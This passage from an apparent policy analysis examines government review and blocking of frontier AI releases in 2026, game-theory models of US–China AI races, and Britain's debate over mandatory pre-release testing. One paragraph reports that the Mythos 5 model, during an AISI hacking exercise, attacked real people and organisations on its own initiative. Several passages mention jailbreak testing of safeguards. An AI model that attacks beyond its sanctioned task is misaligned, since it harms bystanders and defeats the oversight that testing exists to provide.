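Critics from different political camps call the result licensing or warn that it could become licensing. The Center for American Progress, on the left, argues that the president now decides what standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public gets them. It warns that an administration could secretly name one political party a "trusted partner" before an election and leave out the other, or block one company's model while clearing a competitor's. These abuses are hypothetical, but outsiders would struggle to detect them while the criteria are secret.

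Others thought the government was already abusing its power. The Defense Department had been in a dispute with Anthropic since February and had sought to label the company a "supply chain risk". Adam Thierer, a fellow at the libertarian R Street Institute, said in the institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) that the administration's priorities had apparently shifted to "first and foremost taking down Anthropic".

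The delay to GPT-5.6 later in June weakens that explanation, since a government interested only in punishing Anthropic would have had no reason to hold back OpenAI's model. Anthropic did get harsher treatment, but if the official who spoke to Axios was right, Anthropic had first refused a request to pause, whereas OpenAI agreed to one. The evidence does not show whether the government was reacting to that refusal or to the older dispute.

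Just Security worried more about the companies' smaller rivals. Large developers may welcome an arrangement in which they help write the rules and are treated as trusted insiders, while newcomers have no published criteria to meet. The law firm A&O Shearman was already urging companies to approach agencies "proactively" to improve their chances of becoming trusted partners. In ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), Kristian Stout supported the order because it rejected mandatory licensing, but warned that the review could favour incumbents and give future administrations too much leverage.

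There is also a serious case for the government's intervention. A successful attack on defence networks could do lasting damage, whereas the government can lift a ban on a hosted model as soon as its own systems are ready. Preventing such an attack would easily justify losing two models for 19 days. Even the Center for American Progress conceded that the action against Mythos "may have been legitimate" and that another administration might have done the same.

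This case holds only if the models gave attackers something they did not already have, and Anthropic denied that they did. The company reported that testers, including the US government, had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. It also argued that if the government recalled every company's models over narrow jailbreaks, all new releases would stop. AISI's experience supports this argument, since it has found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it has tested. The government may have had better evidence than Anthropic saw, but it has not published any.

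In late July, Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations during a hacking exercise at AISI. The incident showed that the model could be dangerous, but it does not settle whether the June directive was right. The model attacked on its own initiative, with some safety filters off, whereas Anthropic understood the directive to be about users getting past the safeguards. The model had also been back on the market for almost four weeks at the time of the incident.

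The administration rejects the idea that it is licensing AI. In the order, it promises to avoid "overly burdensome regulation". The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and keep America's lead in AI. IAPP reported that Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, called it a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry". On 9 October, however, the administration's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, which The Straits Times took as a sign that Trump's opposition to binding safety requirements might be shifting.

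The administration is right that this is not legally licensing, because a developer can release a model unless the government acts to stop it. It is closer to a power to block, the fourth rung of the ladder in the first section, but without the independent test that should come before a block. In practice, the GPT-5.6 launch worked much like the fifth rung, since OpenAI waited for approval. Transformer, which accepts that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, called the result the "worst version" of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after release. Anthropic objected on similar grounds. It supports a government power to block unsafe models, but under a process set by statute and based on technical facts.

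### The bills in Congress

Congress has begun work on a statute but has not passed one. On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would require twice-yearly audits of the leading developers and freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

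In July a bipartisan group introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill drawn from that draft, to require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, suggested that the bill, H.R. 9925, could become the first comprehensive national framework for overseeing frontier AI. Eleven AI bills left committee over the summer, including one that would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits from advanced AI developers, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and supporters would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

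Audits and transparency reports would give the government more information about the companies, but they would not limit what it can do with export controls. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider giving the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model. It also wants Congress to consider requiring public disclosure and access to the courts whenever an administration restricts one, "regardless of the authority used". That last condition is the most important, because if the safeguards applied only to the new power, an administration could avoid them by sending another export control letter. The Center sees the FRONTIER Act and a separate AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts at parts of this proposal.

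## Does it pay a country that builds frontier AI to act alone?

A country that leads in frontier AI would probably gain from requiring a short safety review before release, even if no other country did. The gain could disappear if many of its users switched to a riskier foreign model, or if the review took up most of the country's lead. In practice, this mainly concerns the United States, whose companies make the most capable models, and China, whose companies are a few months behind.

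### The case for acting alone

American developers have their offices and many of their customers in the United States, so a serious accident with one of their models would probably do much of its damage there. The US government could then justify a review by the safety of its own citizens, without counting any benefit to other countries. This argument is clearer for a cyberattack on local hospitals than for a pandemic, but even a worldwide disaster would greatly harm a country of that size.

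Testing must also make an accident less likely, for example by finding faults that the developer then fixes. It does not have to prove that a model is safe.

The remaining premise is that the delay does less harm than it prevents. Developers lose sales while they wait, and users go without a better product. Some safety is lost too, because some of those users would have used the product to protect themselves. In the mathematical model in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, holding an AI model back gives attackers an advantage in access whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do. A foreign intelligence agency might steal the new model or use a rival one, while the two people who run a small hospital's computers would have to wait.

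Another advantage of a national rule is that it binds all of a country's developers at once. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled a race between three companies and found that when one slowed down alone, its rivals slowed only part of the way, so the industry got only part of the reduction in risk that a common rule would have brought. Voluntary agreements have not taken the place of a common rule. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. As Gan points out, the accord sets no penalties and no limit on how fast they develop AI.

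### What happens if users switch

The usual objection to acting alone is that a national rule cannot reach developers elsewhere. CeSIA's *International Governance*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, argues that developers in countries with laxer standards could still release dangerous systems that affect the whole world, and that governments may avoid strict rules for fear of falling behind. Worse, in a country with its own AI industry, a pre-deployment review could make citizens less safe by pushing them towards foreign models that nobody has tested.

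A simple formula shows when this would happen:

Net gain = H × [p − (1 − s)p′ − sq] − C

- H is the harm at home if an accident happens.
- p is the probability of an accident without testing, and p′ is the probability with testing.
- s is the share of use that moves to an untested foreign model.
- q is the probability of an accident if everyone used that foreign model.
- C is the cost of the delay.

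Suppose an accident would do $2 trillion of harm at home, testing cuts its probability from 1 percent to 0.6 percent, and the delay costs $5 billion. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones.

| Share that switches (s) | Risk of the foreign model (q) | Expected harm avoided | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | $8.0 billion | $3.0 billion |
| 5% | 2% | $6.6 billion | $1.6 billion |
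| 20% | 1% | $6.4 billion | $1.4 billion |
| 20% | 2% | $2.4 billion | −$2.6 billion |

In the bottom row, a fifth of use moves to a model more than three times as risky as the tested one, which removes most of the benefit of testing. With a foreign model that risky, the country breaks even when about 11 percent of use switches. If more than 29 percent switches, testing increases the expected harm at home, so it would be a mistake even if it caused no delay. If the foreign model is only as risky as an untested domestic one (1 percent), the country gains as long as less than 37.5 percent of use switches.

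The quality of the tests matters as much as switching. Even if nobody switches, testing has to prevent a quarter of accidents to cover the cost of a $5 billion delay. The result also depends on how much harm one expects from a catastrophe. Somebody who expects $20 trillion instead of $2 trillion would calculate a net gain of $19 billion in the bottom row, because the harm avoided grows tenfold while the cost of delay stays the same.

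The government can also influence how many users switch. If it requires the same test of foreign models, as Hassabis proposes, domestic companies cannot legally switch to an untested hosted service. The government would have much less control over downloaded weights.

The formula leaves out accidents that start abroad and cross the border. A domestic review affects these only if it pushes foreign customers towards the untested model. The formula also treats the rival's decision not to test as fixed, although a rival government may have good reasons of its own to test.

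### When the rival can test too

Suppose two countries have the same costs and risks, and each would lose $2.6 billion by testing alone. If both test, nobody switches to an untested model and each gains $3 billion. If neither tests, nothing changes. Their choices depend on G, the amount a country gains by skipping the tests while the other runs them, for example by winning the other's customers.

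If G is $4 billion, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by not testing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both tested than if neither did. If G is $1 billion, they face an assurance game. Each wants to test if the other does, since testing then yields $3 billion rather than $1 billion, but neither wants to be the only one testing.

| | G = $1 billion | G = $4 billion |
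|---|---|---|
| Testing alone loses $2.6 billion (s = 20%, q = 2%) | Assurance game: each will test if the other does | Prisoner's dilemma: neither tests without an enforceable agreement |
| Testing alone gains $1.4 billion (s = 20%, q = 1%) | Each tests whatever the other does | Each would test alone, but prefers to leave it to the other |

In an assurance game, going first can benefit a country. Once it passes a public law requiring tests, its rival knows it would not be testing alone, so the rival's best response is to test as well. In a prisoner's dilemma, the rival would skip testing and take the $4 billion. A government unsure which game it is in would expect to gain from going first only if it thought the rival was at least 46 percent likely to follow. This threshold could be lower if the government could repeal the law quickly when the rival did not follow.

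Economists disagree about which game best describes AI. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models pauses in development by two countries as a prisoner's dilemma. In the paper's example, a country's payoff is 3.2 if it advances while the other pauses, 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it pauses alone.

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the answer instead depends on how great the danger is. They model two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Whenever the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. The firms race if the risk is low and hold back out of self-interest if it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can last, much as in an assurance game. Holding back is harder when firms can hide their progress, because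 a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before the other responds. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

However, greater danger may not always lead to restraint. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) considers a case in which the risk continues even after every firm has stopped. In that case, a severe but constant risk cannot stop the race, because firms that may lose everything anyway have little left to protect. They slow down only if going further would increase the risk.

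### Models of a race

The best-known model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Each team is given a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

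Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team thinks losing the race is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, μ is 1 and enmity is at its maximum. If neither team knows any team's capability, including its own, both choose a safety level of one half and the probability of disaster is 50 percent. If both teams know both capabilities, the probability rises to 67 percent, because a team that knows its rival is close has a strong reason to cut corners on safety. Halving the enmity lowers these probabilities to zero and 42 percent, respectively. With five teams and maximum enmity, they are 80 and 83 percent.

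When capabilities are public, the leader can choose a safety level as high as its lead divided by e and still win. If it were any more careful, the second team would do better by dropping its own precautions and winning. A national law that required more would therefore let a less careful rival win. In the model, the leader already takes as much care as its lead allows, because it would bear the full harm of a disaster. A real company can lose no more than it owns, so it may take less care than its country would want. A law could require the company to be as careful as its lead allows.

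In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) drop the strong assumption that the best team always wins and model a contest between two states in which better performance only improves the odds. They call a race decisive if a small lead makes victory much more likely, and find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. They also find that, unless a race is highly decisive, it is safer when both states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, because rivals compete less when they discover that their capabilities are far apart. Laws requiring developers to publish what their models can do might therefore reduce the pressure to race, but could increase it if the two countries were close and a small lead greatly improved the odds of winning.

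A larger lead does not always make the world safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe examine when states deploy a technology before learning how to reduce its risks. They conclude that a state that is behind will wait to deploy if it is weak or only moderately hostile, unless it catches up. A capable and very hostile state will neglect safety to gamble for an advantage, and the shared risk falls if it catches up with the leader. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support from an experiment with human players. Their position in the race affected their behaviour, and unsafe development persisted even when they faced substantial risk themselves.

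The leader may be able to persuade such a laggard to hold back by offering something in return. In *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), the laggard sometimes agrees not to pursue one kind of technology in exchange for the leader's other discoveries.

Gan estimates how long a follower would take to catch up with the leader. In the main example, a follower that is six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops completely, because it gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries and has less to copy as the gap closes. A follower that kept pace entirely through its own research would need only six months, and one that also had as much computing power as the leader would need 4.4 months.

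In this example, the probability of a global catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race. It falls to 29 percent if the leader alone stops for 12 months and continues its safety research, and to 27 percent if both stop. The leader therefore gets nearly all the benefit of a joint pause by acting alone, as long as the pause ends before the follower catches up. The example assumes that AI is already automating AI research and that the first country to finish ends the danger from both.

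Other unilateral rules also backfire in the same model. A ceiling on monthly risk lowers the probability that the leader's own AI causes a catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent when there is no rival, but when a rival is racing, the ceiling raises the global probability from 80 to 97 percent. Making researchers use older AI models raises the global probability to 87 percent. Both rules slow the leader late in the race, which lets a careless follower catch up when AI is most dangerous. A delay of the same length would do less damage earlier in the race.

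### How much of the lead would a review use?

Estimates of the American lead in 2026 mostly fall between three and nine months, including the range that Prabhakar and colleagues cited. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, estimated that Chinese open-weight models were four months behind the American frontier, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The gap seemed to be narrowing in July, when Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that China's advances were putting pressure on American companies. By late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could widen to nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

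The table shows how much of the lead a delay would use if the country lost a day for every day of review.

| Delay | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 9-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 days (GPT-5.6 in summer 2026) | 13% | 7% | 4% |
| 30 days (the maximum notice in Hassabis's plan) | 33% | 17% | 11% |
| 90 days (the government's early access in the draft executive order) | 100% | 50% | 33% |

A 30-day review seems short enough to preserve some of the lead, even at the low end, while a 90-day review could use up all of it. The open-ended reviews in some proposals are harder to defend on this measure.

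Most of these figures probably overstate the loss, because a developer can keep working on its next model while testers examine the last one. Suppose the best American model is six months ahead and a new rule makes every release a month late. The lead among public models falls to five months with the first late release and stays there, because the delays do not accumulate. American customers can still use the previous model during the review, and if it is better than anything from China, few of them have a reason to switch.

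This reasoning applies only to rules about public release. A rule that also stopped a developer's staff from using a new model would slow research, since AI now does a growing share of it. Each review would delay the next model, and the delays could accumulate. Rules for internal use may still be worth having, because Anthropic considers internal use the more likely route to a catastrophe from misalignment, but they would reduce the lead more than release rules would.

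tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that the current gap is a poor guide to what would happen if American companies slowed down. Some Chinese capability comes from China's own chips, data and researchers, but some comes from distilling American models, smuggling chips and espionage. If Chinese companies rely heavily on copying, a delay to an American release also delays them. If they could keep up through their own research, the same delay would cost the United States more. In Gan's example, halving the rate at which knowledge reaches the follower gives the leader about three more months before the follower catches up. Better security could therefore pay for a review several times over.

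### How risky is the alternative?

The best evidence that Chinese models would be a riskier substitute comes from Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition between the United States and China. It reports that in 2025 only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results, and none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. CAISI found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking method, compared with 8 percent for the American models used for comparison.

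Anthropic competes with these companies and wants tighter controls on them, but the second finding comes from a government tester. That finding suggests that q is higher than p′ for misuse, but it doesn't show that q is twelve times higher, because a less capable model may agree to help with a weapon and still give useless advice. The difference in risk could grow as Chinese models improve, particularly for those with downloadable weights.

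The share of users who would switch is less certain. Anthropic notes that businesses have been slower to adopt Chinese open-weight models than the leading closed ones. Tom's Hardware describes the Chinese models as drastically cheaper, so most businesses evidently don't switch for price alone. A month's wait for the newest American model probably would not lead many more of them to switch, although a long or unpredictable ban might.

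China has its own filing rules for public chatbots, which weakens the claim that only the United States would be slowing down. But those rules mainly concern content, so they do little to lower q.

### The argument about losing to China

In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, Amodei described the common objection that China will jump ahead if American safety laws slow the United States down. He called the argument "absolutely correct". American companies can trust a safety law because it binds their domestic competitors too, but no authority can bind both the United States and China. RANE, a risk intelligence company, similarly warned that the release limits of June 2026 could slow American innovation and hand Chinese rivals a victory.

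If a safety review caused the United States to lose its lead in AI, the harm could go far beyond lost sales. Anthropic expects AI to strengthen both the Chinese armed forces and the state's ability to monitor and repress its citizens. It argues that if a Chinese developer had built a model like Mythos first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into critical American infrastructure. If these claims are right, even a small chance that a review would lead to the loss of the US lead adds a large sum to C. In the illustrative model with no switching, a 0.1 percent chance of a $3 trillion strategic loss would cancel the entire gain.

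But a rule about public release need not delay use by the country's own armed forces. The June executive order already invites developers to give the government early access, so defence agencies could use a model while the public waited. Access to chips also probably affects the country's lead more than a month's delay does. According to a forecast that Anthropic cites, Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

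Amodei wanted to use chip export controls to make time for safety. With a two-year lead, the United States might spend six months making its models safe and still be ahead. At that ratio, a four-month lead would leave one month for safety, which is enough for the longest review Hassabis proposes. Anthropic adds that governments may not dare to require tests if the United States and China are nearly level. On this view, competition with China is a reason to protect the lead and use part of it for testing.

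However, chip controls can backfire. According to CeSIA, when the United States restricted exports of satellite technology in the 1990s, its share of the world market fell from 73 to 25 percent in a decade, while China developed its own capabilities faster. If chip controls had a similar effect, the United States would eventually have less time for testing. Amodei thought China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years, but that this would be too late to matter because the critical period would be over by 2030.

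Much of the disagreement depends on whether a small lead is decisive. Anthropic itself warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line after which one side has won. In a continuing competition, a month's delay loses roughly a month's advantage, but that month could matter much more if AI soon speeds up its own development. In Gan's scenario, a full-speed programme to build AI that outperforms the best human scientists takes 18 months, and covers the second half of the distance in only three of them. A 30-day review that sets a country back only a little today could set it back much further at that stage, although an untested model would also be much more dangerous.

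In 2025 Amodei thought the evidence of danger was far too weak to make two competing superpowers pause. His position changed as the technology advanced, and by September 2026, as Fudenberg and Koh recount, he was calling for developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists then urged the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. Slowing development would put much more of the lead at risk than a month of testing would, so the argument about China is a stronger reason to seek an international agreement on the pace of development than to postpone a domestic test.

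## Does it pay a country that imports frontier AI to act alone?

A country that imports its frontier AI does not risk losing a lead in the technology by testing it. Its main risk is that developers will release their newest models there late or not at all. On past evidence, a large market may wait weeks or months for a product but seldom loses it permanently. A short safety test is therefore probably worth the risk for a country of Britain's size, provided the law is flexible about who does the testing. A small country would do better to rely on tests that others have already run.

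### What changes when the developers are abroad

An importing country can only set conditions for sale at home. It cannot stop a foreign company from training a model, using it internally or selling it elsewhere. British law, for example, could do nothing about a model that escaped its developer's control in California, and it would do little about a criminal abroad who used an American model to attack a British hospital.

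A test in Britain reduces those dangers only if the developer fixes the version it sells everywhere, which sometimes happens. According to CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, Britain's AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before releasing the model in 2025. Americans gained from those fixes as much as the British did. An importer therefore pays for testing that mostly protects people in other countries, and may be tempted to leave it to the United States.

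The case for a law depends mainly on whether developers would respond with a delay or a lasting withdrawal, because a withdrawal could do far more economic damage. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on Britain's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, cites estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion to Britain's annual output each year, making the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. On the highest estimate, output would be about £3 billion a year lower if Britain were always a month behind in using AI, and £400 billion a year lower within a decade if it were shut out completely.

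### Britain's dispute

The argument became public over one weekend in December 2026. On Saturday the 5th, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, warned the Doha Forum in Qatar that countries were "throwing up walls around sovereign capability" just as they became more dependent on one another (Metreweli, 2026, *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026*). She asked developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai" to let independent evaluators test the most advanced models before release (Lin, 2026, *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China*). She was especially concerned about releasing models with downloadable weights, which she called "a one-way door".

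Metreweli compared such testing with the safety checks on aircraft and medicines, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). She also contrasted the more than £2 trillion the world spends on AI each year with AISI's £80 million, which is 0.004 percent of that amount. Constantin's *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines* (2026) takes the percentage from her speech.

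The next day the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to test. He told the BBC that a legal step would be difficult if it meant Britain "lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*). He argued that no country could pass such a law alone and that much of the race was between the United States and China. He also said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

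Reynolds and Metreweli disagree less than the timing suggests. Metreweli addressed her request to developers and wanted independent testing to become normal practice, which could happen without a statute. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, opposes Reynolds more directly. He answered that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. His committee had reported on 18 November that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, or any action when officials and a company disagree about a model's safety. It listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of a legal right to examine models and the lack of a power to halt their deployment.

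Reynolds also said that proposing rules with no one to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. This understates Britain's position. The committee accepts that most of the leading models come from companies based in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. But those companies have British customers, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Reynolds is right that Britain cannot slow the race between the United States and China, but it can still set conditions for selling models in Britain.

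His own government has not ruled out acting alone. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported that in October the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to agree international safeguards in 2027, including a proposed Manchester Compact, but according to Business Quarter he has kept the option of introducing protections before the talks finish. A power that officials may choose to use is less likely to delay a launch than a duty that applies to every model, but it is still the kind of unilateral legal step Reynolds warned about.

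### Two kinds of access

"Access" can mean that British businesses can use a model once it is on sale, or that AISI can examine it beforehand. Reynolds was talking mainly about business use. According to a Guardian report that Constantin cites, officials also fear that AISI could lose its early access to American models if the UK creates a regulator.

This fear is reasonable. At present a developer can show AISI an unfinished model knowing that the institute may find faults but cannot ban it. If the same findings could keep the model off the British market, the developer would have a reason to share less or later. A law could compel access, but only from companies that wanted to sell in Britain, and probably only to the models they meant to sell there. Britain might exchange broad, informal access for a narrower legal right to access that companies could not withdraw at will.

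The informal arrangement has not been very secure, however. In 2024 a committee of MPs found that the institute could not access some developers' models before release, despite the promises made at Bletchley Park (Rowe, *MPs on AI*). In September 2026, after the White House asked American companies to let US agencies see new models first, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos 5.1. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI. Access returned in October after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026).

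British customers fared no better in June, when the US export directive took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. When the US government relaxed the ban two weeks later, it first let Anthropic supply some "trusted" American firms (South China Morning Post, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*, 2026). Britain thus lost both kinds of access within four months, although it had not passed any AI safety law.

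This doesn't prove that a law would be harmless, and a badly drafted one could have made September worse. If Britain had required AISI to test every frontier model before sale while the White House was keeping models from AISI, nobody could lawfully have sold those models in Britain until the White House let AISI test them. A British statute would need to let officials accept an American test, or waive their own, when a developer's government blocks British testing.

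### What companies have done before

British caution is partly due to Europe's reputation. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June (Parallel Parliament, 2026), one speaker said that Britain feared impeding growth and pointed to Europe, "where regulation has damaged innovation". AI companies have launched several products late in the EU, or not at all.

| Product | Missing from | How long | Reason given | Area of law |
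|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Italy | 4 weeks from 31 March 2023 | No legal basis for collecting personal data to train the model; no age checks | Privacy |
| Bard, Google's chatbot | EU | 16 weeks after its US and British launch in March 2023 | Ireland's regulator had too little information about data protection | Privacy |
| Anthropic's Claude app | EU | 10 months after its US and British launch in July 2023 | None tied to a particular law | Unclear |
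| Meta AI, an assistant | EU | 9 months from June 2024 | Dispute over training on users' posts | Privacy |
| Meta's Llama models that handle images | EU | From September 2024; the April 2025 licence still excluded EU companies | Unpredictable regulation | Mainly privacy |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | EU | 5 months after its US launch in October 2024 | Duties to make products work with competitors' | Competition |
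| Sora, OpenAI's video generator | EU and Britain | 12 weeks from December 2024 | None tied to a particular law | Unclear |

Privacy law accounts for four of the seven cases and competition law for one. In the other two, the company cited no particular law. None of the stated reasons was a rule about catastrophic risk. Britain also had to wait for Sora, although it had no AI law, so declining to legislate on AI does not guarantee that a country will be among the first to get a new product.

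In most of these cases, the product became available once the company had changed it or knew what the regulator wanted. In Italy, OpenAI published a clearer explanation of how it used personal data, let people object to their data being used in training and added an age check. Google gave Bard's users more information and more control over their data. Meta returned to the EU with a simpler assistant. It also went ahead with training on Europeans' public posts after European regulators explained in December 2024 how privacy law applied to AI models. Llama is the exception, since Meta kept the exclusion for the next generation of models.

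Even a short absence can reduce output. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries around the time of the ChatGPT suspension. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools for getting around the block, which may explain part of the recovery. Similar evasion would weaken a safety rule.

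This evidence bears only indirectly on safety law. A privacy regulator may object to the way a company built its model, which is expensive to change, whereas a safety regulator would need a few weeks' access for testing and might require better safeguards. It might also find a problem that the developer cannot fix. The closest precedent is the EU's safety duties for the largest models, which took effect in August 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 in Europe five days later, at the same time as elsewhere. That is only mildly encouraging, because the Commission could not yet enforce the duties and they did not require developers to wait for an official test.

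### When a developer would really leave

Companies sometimes threaten to leave when they don't intend to. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave, and it has since signed the EU's Code of Practice.

Companies do sometimes carry out their threats, though. Since August 2023 Meta has blocked news on its platforms in Canada to avoid paying publishers under a new law. Google agreed to pay about C$100 million a year under the same law, because news mattered more to a search engine than to a social network. In February 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest encryption for cloud storage from British users after the government demanded a way to read the data. Apple's case is the better precedent for Reynolds because it happened in Britain, but Apple was protecting a promise it had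 made to customers everywhere. A confidential safety test would not normally make a product worse for customers in other countries.

Whether a company stays in a country's market depends largely on what it earns there and what it would have to spend to stay. Suppose a developer sells $40 billion of AI services a year, divided among countries in proportion to the size of their economies, and keeps 20 percent after the cost of serving its customers. A full national test of its models costs $50 million a year, counting staff, computing and lost sales. If the country accepts another government's test and only checks the results, the cost falls to $5 million. These figures are invented, apart from the approximate sizes of the economies.

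| Market | Annual sales | Annual profit with no test | With a full separate test | With another country's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU (17% of the world economy) | $6.8 billion | $1,360 million | $1,310 million | $1,355 million |
| Britain (3%) | $1.2 billion | $240 million | $190 million | $235 million |
| New Zealand (0.2%) | $80 million | $16 million | −$34 million | $11 million |
| Ten countries of New Zealand's size sharing one test | $800 million | $160 million | $110 million | $155 million |

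The developer would stay in the EU and Britain even if each demanded a full test of its own. It would leave New Zealand unless New Zealand accepted a test from elsewhere. The break-even point is $250 million in sales, which corresponds to an economy about the size of Belgium's.

The table omits one reason for a developer to leave Britain and one reason to stay. A developer might give up a profitable market to discourage other countries from copying Britain. If it expected 20 more countries to do so, each with a separate $50 million test, those tests would cost it $1 billion a year, far more than its British profit. But a developer that left would lose its British customers to competitors who stayed. The threat would be more serious if all the leading developers left, but an agreement to do so would invite action under competition law.

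A developer is more likely to launch late in Britain than to leave the British market, and the length of the delay depends on when testing starts. Suppose a developer gives US officials a model 30 days before release. If AISI starts testing the same day and finishes within those 30 days, British customers need not wait. If AISI can start only after the Americans have finished, a month-long test delays the British launch by a month.

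### Large, middle-sized and small importers

The EU can probably insist on its own test, but it may struggle to carry one out quickly enough, given its AI Office's small staff.

Britain has a smaller market but an unusually good testing institute, AISI. According to CEPA, AISI was the only body outside the United States with access to Mythos to judge its safety. Developers benefit when it finds faults in their models, so Britain can offer them a reason to cooperate that few other countries can, provided the tests stay quick and confidential. Britain could begin with a guaranteed right of access and a power to delay a model only when testers find a severe danger, so that harmless releases stay on schedule.

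A middle-sized country would find it harder to resist the American government than the companies. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on digital services two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. That August, Trump threatened to impose tariffs and restrict exports of chips and other technology to countries whose digital taxes or rules discriminated against American companies. A government that depends on American AI would have to consider whether Washington would see a safety test as discrimination. Applying the same test to Chinese and British models would help answer that charge.

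A separate test makes little sense for a country with neither a large market nor a testing institute. Such a country could instead require sellers to show that a model had passed a recognised test abroad and to report serious incidents to its authorities. It could also apply a stricter standard to its own purchases, for example by barring hospitals and ministries from using untested models. A developer that chose not to meet the purchasing standard would lose some public contracts but could still sell to everyone else.

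Countries that import AI have little control over models with downloadable weights. In January 2025 the makers of DeepSeek's chatbot told Italy's privacy regulator that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. Italy ordered them to stop processing Italians' data, but anyone could still download the model's weights. According to Lin, Alibaba said in August 2026 that people had downloaded its Qwen models more than 3 billion times in six months. If a British law drove hosted American models away, some users would turn to models like these. Britain could require a test before a company offered such a model as a paid service, or before a bank or power company relied on it, but it could not realistically police private copies.

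### Importers acting together

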